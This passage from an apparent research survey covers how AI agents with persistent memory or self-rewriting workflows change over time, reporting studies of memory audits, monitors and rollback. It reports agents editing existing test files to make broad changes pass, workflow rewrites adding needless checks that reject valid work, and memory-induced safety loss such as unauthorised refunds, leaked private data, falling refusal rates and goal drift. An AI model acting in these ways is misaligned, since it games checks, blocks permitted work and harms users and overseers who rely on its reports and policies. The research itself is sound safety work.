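Qin and colleagues chose related tasks so that experience could be useful. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) instead uses existing tests without clearing the session between tasks. In GAIA2, an agent acts as a personal assistant on a simulated phone and does up to 20 tasks in a row. In SWE-Bench Pro, it fixes up to 40 issues from the same software project. The researchers restore the project's original code before each issue, but the agent keeps its conversation and its own files.

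The table shows success rates in per cent, from the stateless run to the stateful one.

| Model | Phone, finding information | Phone, carrying out actions | Software issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 → 86.2 | 83.2 → 80.2 | 51.0 → 50.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.2 → 92.1 | 70.9 → 68.2 | 53.8 → 53.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81.3 → 76.0 | 70.1 → 63.8 | 50.4 → 44.3 |

Keeping the session raised the average in only one of the nine cases. DeepSeek lost 5.9 points on average. The other two models stayed close to their stateless scores, but their results on software became less consistent. The share of issues that GPT-5.4 solved in all three runs fell from 44.5% in the stateless setting to 36.9% in the stateful one.

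All three models did less work per task, producing 20% to 60% fewer output tokens and, on software tasks, looking at 24% to 32% fewer files. This can be efficient, because an agent that already knows a project doesn't need to explore it again, but the agent can also repeat earlier mistakes. On the simulated phone, one agent wrote a script that stopped after fetching 130 contacts, and reused it in later tasks without checking whether there were more. Runs with scripts that had a fixed limit like this succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs with scripts that checked they had fetched everything. The two groups of runs may have differed in other ways, such as task difficulty.

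DeepSeek's changes on software were more worrying. It edited existing test files 542 times in the stateful runs, compared with 56 times in the stateless ones, often to fit broad changes it had made to the code.

All three models solved fewer issues with a larger context window. By default, the harness summarised older history when the session approached 200,000 tokens. With a million-token window, sessions kept up to 900,000 tokens of raw history. GPT-5.4 fell 4.3 points below its stateless score, Opus 4.6 fell 7.1 and DeepSeek 15.1. Full history had worked well in Asawa and colleagues' tests, but their tasks shared a structure that the agent could discover.

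Persistent sessions can also expose flaws in a test. In a pilot run that Froger and colleagues excluded from their results, a faulty set-up left the real fixes in the project's hidden history. The stateful agents found the fixes during the early tasks and were solving every issue by the third task, while the stateless agents never used them.

### Training an agent to work after a long history

Froger and colleagues then tested whether training could make a model better at handling its own history. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Normally each task starts in an empty session. In their method, Seq-RL, the model, Muse Glimmer-30B, starts with about 100,000 tokens of an earlier session that includes many failures. It then does six new tasks in a row. The reward for task $i$ is

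$$R_i = 0.85\,r_i + 0.15\,\bar r_{\text{later}}$$

where $r_i$ is the score on that task and $\bar r_{\text{later}}$ is the average score on the tasks after it. The last task counts only its own score. If the model succeeds on the first task and on three of the next five, the first earns $0.85 + 0.15 \times 0.6 = 0.94$. A script that solves one task but misleads the agent later therefore earns less.

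Training used only phone-assistant tasks, but the largest improvement was on software. Muse's stateful score on software rose from 25.6% to 42.0%, while ordinary training on single tasks left it at 24.4%. Most of the improvement came from practising after a long history. The model reached 41.3% when Froger and colleagues added the earlier session but still trained on one task at a time. The main effect of also training on sequences was to cut output tokens by 21% to 41% across the three tests.

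The trained model still solved more software issues without its history of earlier work (48.0%) than with it. Training reduced the harm from that history but did not make it helpful.

### Building on one's own code

Froger and colleagues restore the project before each issue, so an agent never has to build on its own fixes. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), the agent must extend its own code at each stage, with only the code carried over and the conversation erased. The benchmark has 36 problems with a total of 196 stages. In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files, then adds support for JavaScript and C++, more complex search patterns, automatic fixes and finally three more languages. If the agent tied its first version closely to Python, it has to rewrite a lot of code to add the other languages.

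The instructions describe only what the program should do, so the agent decides how to organise the code, and it never sees the tests. A stage counts as solved only if the program passes all of that stage's tests and those from earlier stages. GPT-5.5 did best of the 15 models, solving 14.8% of stages, and no model solved every stage of any problem. Without the tests from earlier stages, GPT-5.5 solved 28.1%, so some of its failures came from earlier features that had never worked or had stopped working.

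Orlanski and colleagues also measured how the code changed. One measure, erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that is in its most complicated functions, defined as those with more than ten independent paths. They calculate each function's complexity as $c\sqrt{n}$, where $c$ is the number of independent paths through it and $n$ is its number of lines of code. Suppose a program has one function with 12 paths and 100 lines, and five functions with 4 paths and 16 lines each. The first function's complexity is 120 and the other five total 80, so erosion is $120/200 = 0.6$.

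Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of the histories of 473 human-run Python projects. It averaged 0.68 for agents and 0.34 for the human projects. Agents' programs also contained about 2.3 times as much duplicated or needlessly wordy code. The comparison is imperfect because most of the human projects are older and larger than the agents' programs, and a single human change is often much smaller than a new feature.

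The average cost of a stage grew by a factor of 2.2 from the first to the last, while the pass rate on basic tests fell from 64.6% to 35.5%. Messy code is a plausible cause, but later stages may also be harder. Giving some agents a clean version of the program before a late stage would show how much their own code had hurt their results. The main experiment doesn't do this because it would stop early decisions from causing later problems.

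Telling agents to avoid bad code improved the code's initial quality but generally didn't stop that quality from declining. With GPT-5.5, these instructions cut average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of solved stages also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Cleaner code did not make the agent better at extending it, at least over the three to eight stages of these problems.

### What still separates these tests from deployment

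The longest run on Continual Learning Exam took 102 hours of agent time, roughly two and a half working weeks for a person. Qin and colleagues' streams last at most two and a half hours. The team also tested GPT-5.4 on longer streams, where its search score after six earlier tasks was 31.4 points lower than in a fresh session. That was a single run, but it suggests that results from short streams may not hold for longer ones.

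**Quality of feedback.** Agents taking Continual Learning Exam find out whether each submission passed and, in the second trial, roughly what was wrong. SlopCodeBench agents get no test results. Users of a deployed agent might praise a wrong answer, complain about a correct one or notice a mistake months later. None of these benchmarks measures how agents learn from such unreliable feedback.

Each of these agents works in one role at a time, although it may deal with simulated colleagues. Lenton and colleagues' puzzle streams had up to four users, but an agent in a large company could learn from thousands, whose preferences may conflict.

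A complete second-trial run of *Continual Learning Exam* cost between $12 and $721, depending on the system. A stateless run would add a similar amount, and repeating both several times would cost thousands of dollars for the most expensive system. The expense of repeat runs makes it harder to tell small gains from chance. Counting only output tokens also understates the cost of deployed agents, because a longer history gives the model more text to read at every step.

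**Replacing the model.** None of these five benchmarks tests what happens when a company switches to a new model but keeps the notes and files that the old one left behind. Continual Learning Exam ran three generations of Gemini Flash separately, and in the second trial versions 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 passed 23.5%, 33.7% and 30.7% of levels. A newer model can therefore do worse even when it starts with an empty memory. Goyal and Ray tested a switch, but only with small models and artificial histories.

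## Does learning from experience change an agent's behaviour and safety?

Behavioural drift is a change in how an agent acts, including how safely, caused by its accumulated experience. When Froger and colleagues let DeepSeek V4 Pro keep its session between software tasks, it edited test files far more often and solved fewer issues. An agent's behaviour can also get worse while its score stays the same or rises.

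An agent may lose a skill, which researchers can detect by retesting it on old tasks. It may also copy its own past mistakes, so that one wrong answer leads to many. Or it may become less safe or less faithful to its instructions, for instance by leaking private data or breaking company policy, and this can happen without lowering its task scores.

Most lifelong learning benchmarks would miss a change in an agent's behaviour or safety. StreamBench, LifelongAgentBench and AgentCL score success, while Continual Learning Bench, SEA-Eval and Continual-ARC also reward agents for needing fewer queries, tokens or attempts. SlopCodeBench tracks how an agent's code deteriorates, and EvoArena counts how often an agent breaks software that used to work. But an agent could start leaking its users' data and keep the same score on all of these benchmarks, as long as it still completed its tasks. The evidence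 on safety comes mainly from separate studies.

### How "refund at once" becomes a rule

Suppose a shop allows refunds within 30 days, and its customer-service agent learns from customer ratings. A customer's kettle breaks after a week, the agent refunds the money immediately, and the customer gives the agent five stars. The agent saves the lesson "refund at once". The shop's policy allowed this refund, but the lesson leaves out the 30-day limit, so following it could lead the agent to give refunds the policy doesn't allow.

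Later, someone asks to return a jacket after three months. The harness retrieves the note because the two requests are similar. The refund policy is still in the agent's instructions, but the context window now also contains a lesson from an interaction that received five stars. If the agent follows the lesson, it probably gets another five stars and stores a second success. The ratings measure satisfaction rather than compliance, so the agent's score can rise as it breaks the policy more often.

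Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, observed something similar in a simulation. An agent running on Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, dealt with customers for 100 rounds, and the researchers gave it ten test queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. This is only one scenario with ten test queries, but it shows that a single rewarded mistake can make an agent much less safe.

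The researchers also wrote 40 cases by hand, covering sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case had a history of actions and ratings followed by a new request. None of the seven models acted unsafely without the histories, but with them the models did so in 71.8% of cases on average. In one case, a patient had been shot, and the medical agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

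### Losing skills while adapting

Agents can forget after a harmful history, as in *PATH-Bench*, and they can also lose skills by rewriting themselves for new work. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) call this capability erosion in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*. In one experiment, an agent started with a workflow for simple customer-service tasks. The workflow was a program that set the order of the agent's prompts and checks, and a language model repeatedly rewrote it in response to failures on harder tasks.

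The rewrites kept adding checks. Each one made sense for some difficult task, but together they led the agent to reject valid actions and abandon tasks it could have finished. To prevent this, Yu and colleagues add a penalty for departing from what worked before. If $R$ is the agent's changeable part (here the workflow), the update minimises

$$L_{\text{new}}(R) + \lambda\,\Omega(R, R_{\text{old}})$$

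where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on new tasks, $\Omega$ measures how far $R$ has moved from the features that supported old tasks, and $\lambda$ sets how much that matters. With $\lambda = 0$, the agent adapts to the new tasks and nothing protects the old ones. For workflows, the penalty is in practice a reminder to the rewriting model of the original workflow's goals, output rules and safeguards.

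When GPT-5.1 did the rewriting, the agent solved 41.8% of simple tasks without the reminder and 52.8% with it. It also solved more of the hard tasks with the reminder (33.4% against 23.9%), so protecting old skills did not hinder new ones. All these scores were measured after the rewriting, so they show that the reminder helped but not how much the agent had lost.

Protection had much smaller effects elsewhere. It raised scores on mathematics problems by 0.3 to 2.6 points in a skill library of limited size, where new skills pushed out old ones. It raised scores by 0.1 to 1.4 points in models that trained on their own correct answers to medical questions. Yu and colleagues present erosion as a problem for every kind of learning, but only the workflow results suggest that the problem is large.

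### Repeating stored mistakes

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied how agents use their own past answers. They tested three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on a network. Before each task, the harness retrieves one to four similar past tasks and the agent's answers to them.

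The more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's answer resembled the stored answer. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. As in StreamBench, it helps when the stored answer is right and can do harm when the stored answer is wrong. The table shows success rates in per cent for four versions of each agent, all of which started with the same 100 to 180 records.

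| What the agent added to memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every answer | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Answers approved by a language model | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Answers that passed a check against the correct one | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing every answer was worse than storing nothing new, although the difference on network attacks was negligible. The researchers tested whether errors caused this by retrieving the same past tasks for the driving agent but replacing its stored answers with correct ones. The agent did better immediately, and its lead over the version that stored all its own answers kept growing, as one would expect if wrong answers were producing more wrong answers.

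Deleting records that had led to poor results helped only when the judge of those results was reliable. When the network agent's judge had the correct answers, deletion raised accuracy from 63.3% to 67.7%. When the judge was a language model, deletion lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%. Deployed agents rarely have the correct answers, so 67.7% is more of an upper limit than a realistic prospect.

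A mistake can also persist after the note containing it is deleted. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe a way this could happen, which they call error reproduction. A faulty rule leads the agent to act wrongly, and the record of those actions goes into its memory. When the agent later draws lessons from its records, it may write the same rule again.

Their remedy is for the agent to keep its records but write new advice for each task and discard that advice afterwards. They compared this with saving the advice, using two models on household tasks and online shopping. Discarding it worked better in all four comparisons, by 3.3 to 28 points. The largest difference was for Llama-4-Scout on household tasks, where the success rate was 54.7% with discarded advice and 26.7% with saved advice. The evidence for error reproduction is weaker, because Wang and colleagues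 found an association between faulty rules and later faulty rules, which does not prove that one caused the other.

### Safety after four kinds of learning

Copied mistakes lower an agent's success rate, so ordinary benchmarks can detect them. Detecting a loss of caution takes a test with requests that the agent should refuse or handle carefully. Shao and colleagues ran such tests before and after agents changed their weights, memory or workflows, and separately tested how safely agents reused tools they had written.

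To study changes to weights, they examined models that had trained on tasks the models themselves generated. All became less safe, and measurements every ten steps showed that the decline was gradual, unlike the sudden change in the refund simulation. One agent that had learned to operate a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites.

A coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through SWE-bench Verified three times and saved strategies to memory. Researchers then asked it for harmful code. With the strategies in its prompt, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. It neither refused nor succeeded on the remaining 25% of requests when it had the strategies.

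Similarly, an agent's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6% after a program spent 20 rounds improving the agent's workflow for ordinary coding tasks. The final workflow looked harmless because it only generated three answers and combined them, but the combining step favoured detailed answers, which are usually more dangerous when the request is harmful.

In the tool tests, each agent first did a harmless task for which it might write a tool, such as unpacking an archive. It then got a similar task in which careless use of the tool could be dangerous, such as unpacking an archive designed to reach files outside its own folder. Averaged over eight models, agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. The main results do not include agents that did the second task without a saved tool, so some of the unsafe behaviour may be ordinary careless coding. *Practice Makes Unsafe*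 (2026) introduces a benchmark for the same kind of risk, which tests whether a skill that an agent saved after a success is unsafe when reused.

### Harmless experience, harmful requests

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether harmless experience alone makes agents less safe. Seven models saved workflows from ordinary web or household tasks, while their weights stayed fixed. The researchers then gave them harmful requests from three safety benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of these requests on which four of the models behaved unsafely, before and after gaining the experience.

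| Model | BrowserART (web) | Agent-SafetyBench (web) | SafeAgentBench (household) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |

All seven models became less safe on all three benchmarks. Some of the 21 declines are small, but such a consistent result is hard to explain by chance.

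To test whether a longer prompt alone would have this effect, Zhao and colleagues replaced the retrieved experience with a similar amount of extra wording in the instructions. This experiment used a different memory method. GPT-4o behaved unsafely on 51% of BrowserART requests with the experience, 38% with the extra wording and 37% with neither. The content of the experience therefore caused most of the increase.

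The researchers then read cases in which an agent had switched from safe to unsafe behaviour. Most of the retrieved experience described how to carry out actions, such as opening a container and placing something inside, and none of it covered when to stop. In 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the experience mainly helped the agent format its output correctly. Formatting errors had previously prevented those agents from doing harm, so part of the measured decline in safety is an increase in ability.

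When agents also stored examples of refusing harmful requests, they complied with fewer of them. But they started refusing harmless requests too.

### Ordinary requests and other people's data

Memory can cause harm even when nobody asks for anything harmful. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant in a medical practice that has notes on one patient's diabetes treatment and family history. When another diabetic patient asks about medication, the assistant retrieves those notes and includes the details in its reply.

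Simply counting violations over time can mislead. In one experiment, an email agent worked through an Enron employee's messages from before the company collapsed. Violations accumulated in both the stateful and the stateless run, partly because the emails themselves became more sensitive.

They therefore kept the test fixed and changed only the memory. After every 200 interactions, they copied the agent's memory and gave the agent the same 40 requests, without letting it store anything new. They counted a violation as memory-induced if the agent's reply was unsafe, its reply without memory was safe, and the unsafe content could have come from the retrieved records. This is close to measuring gain, but it counts only harm and leaves out cases where memory made an unsafe reply safe.

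In two simulated offices with about 4,000 interactions each, the rate generally rose as memory grew. Systems that searched their whole history reached about 30% to 50%, while one that kept only recent material mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. The trend remained when the interactions were shuffled, so the amount of stored material mattered more than its order. Systems that often retrieved summaries tended to do worse than those that retrieved the original text, because a summary can merge facts about different people. In one case, a summary combined two employees' severance payments into a range, and the agent then promised a third employee a figure in the middle of it.

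These rates are a poor estimate of how often violations happen in ordinary use, because the stress test used requests that had already caused a violation in a pilot run. With randomly chosen requests, violation rates were lower but showed the same upward trend.

### Goal drift within one long run

An agent can also drift from its goal during a single task, even when it accumulates nothing but the conversation. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) placed four models from 2024 in a simulated investment fund. The agent's instructions gave it one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News stories and emails from colleagues then pushed it toward a competing goal, such as profit, but none contained an order to change goals.

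If $\phi_b$ is the share of its budget that the agent invests according to its goal without pressure, and $\phi_e$ the share under pressure, then

$$\text{goal drift} = \max(0,\; \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

An agent that falls from 80% to 60% has a goal drift of 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit. Drift fell sharply when the instructions said that this was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore the other one.

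That wording was not enough to prevent drift when the goal had to change. In a second experiment, the instructions told the agent to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to its goal almost perfectly after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. Agents failed to sell their old polluting stocks more often than they bought new ones, so an evaluator who checked only purchases would have missed much of the drift.

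Conversation length does not seem to be the main cause of the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless text of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the phase but replaced the agent's replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their own earlier replies, much as Xiong and colleagues' agents copied stored answers, although most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

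Newer models resist the original pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several other models from 2025 showed almost no drift over 30 steps. But when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, many of them continued its drift. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the experiments. A company that gives a new model its predecessor's history could therefore pass on the predecessor's habits, at least if that history looks like the new model's own work.

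### Constructed histories and newer models

People can also tamper with an agent's memory deliberately, but most of the drift described here happens without an attacker, though researchers often set up the conditions for it. Shao and colleagues wrote their 40 histories to reward the wrong behaviour, and *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) likewise studied agents that repeatedly earned high rewards for breaking their constraints.

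In *MemEvoBench* (2026), agents that started with misleading memories behaved unsafely in 75.9% of cases in the first round and 80.1% in the third, with no steady rise between them. When simulated users also gave biased feedback, the rate rose over time from 71.6% to 87.8%. The clear worsening therefore came from the feedback that the researchers supplied.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) searches for failures without using harmful instructions. A personal assistant that can update its instructions, memory or skills does ordinary tasks and is then tested on privacy and caution. A program repeatedly rewrites the tasks to find a version in which this assistant fails but an otherwise identical one that cannot learn stays safe. The researchers report failures that occur only in the learning assistant. Because the search selects for that contrast, the results show that such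 failures exist and help trace them to a particular update, but they do not show how common the failures are.

Other studies are less open to this objection. Zhao and colleagues' agents, and Shao and colleagues' coding agent, built their memories from standard tasks not designed to cause harm. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) uses constructed memories but compares biased ones with neutral ones. It finds that even a small proportion of biased memories can change an agent's tool calls almost as much as a full set, so bad lessons could still affect behaviour even if they are rare in a real memory. None of these studies estimates how often drift occurs in deployment.

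Many of the largest effects also come from models released in 2024 or 2025. Menon and colleagues' first experiment suggests that newer models drift less, but they are still affected. Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and two smaller Claude models on developers' tasks in which the agent could read passwords but should never reveal them. They filled the agent's memory with up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless work. Violations increased with memory length in all seven combinations of model and harness, though least with Opus. GPT-5.4's violation rate reached 10% (two of 20 tasks) in the OpenClaw harness and 30% (six of 20) in the SecLaw harness. Das and colleagues also found failures in GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.3.

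### Auditing and rolling back memory

Since people can read and edit a text memory, a manager who finds "refund at once" in the shop agent's notes can delete it or add the missing condition. *SkillHarness* (2026) includes such conditions in the skill library by storing each skill with a description of when the agent can safely use it. For the refund skill, the condition could be that the customer bought the item within the last 30 days.

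General warnings help less. When Shao and colleagues told agents to treat memories as references and make their own decisions, the coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below its original 99.4%. Unsafe behaviour in the hand-written cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. Extra safety training also did little to repair one self-trained model, raising its safe rate only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

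Reading an agent's notes also works only if the problem is visible in them. The note "Refund at once" looks suspicious, but the workflows in Zhao and colleagues' experiments were individually harmless, and the medical assistant's notes on its first patient were accurate and useful. An agent could therefore be unsafe even if an auditor had approved every note. Testing a copy of the agent on a fixed set of safety requests after each batch of updates would catch more problems, because it measures how the notes together affect the agent's behaviour.

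Another option is to check what the harness retrieves before the agent replies. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that looks for warning signs such as records about the wrong person. It caught 97% to 98% of memory-induced violations in the two simulated offices. Judging from its published scores, around half of its warnings were false alarms. It would therefore suit a system that responds to a warning by leaving out the doubtful records instead of blocking the reply.

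*ChronoMem* (2026) describes version control for agent memory, like that used for code, so that users can undo a problem they have found. The system logs every change, saves complete snapshots and restores an earlier one when the user asks in ordinary language. Restoring a snapshot is safer than deleting only the note that contains a bad rule, because deletion leaves records of actions taken under that rule, which could lead the agent to write it again. But the agent also loses every useful lesson it has learned since the snapshot.

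Developers can roll back weights too, by restoring an old copy or, in Kansal and colleagues' system, by removing the adapter for a single lesson. But they cannot tell which lesson is bad by reading the adapters.

Rolling back an agent's memory or weights does not undo what the agent has already done. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) therefore includes an agent's outside commitments, such as a half-completed purchase or a calendar reminder, in what its operators must track, and argues that each should be traceable to the stored information that authorised it. For the shop, that would mean recording which note the agent had retrieved before each refund. Without that record, the manager could delete the "refund at once" note but would not know which payments it had caused.
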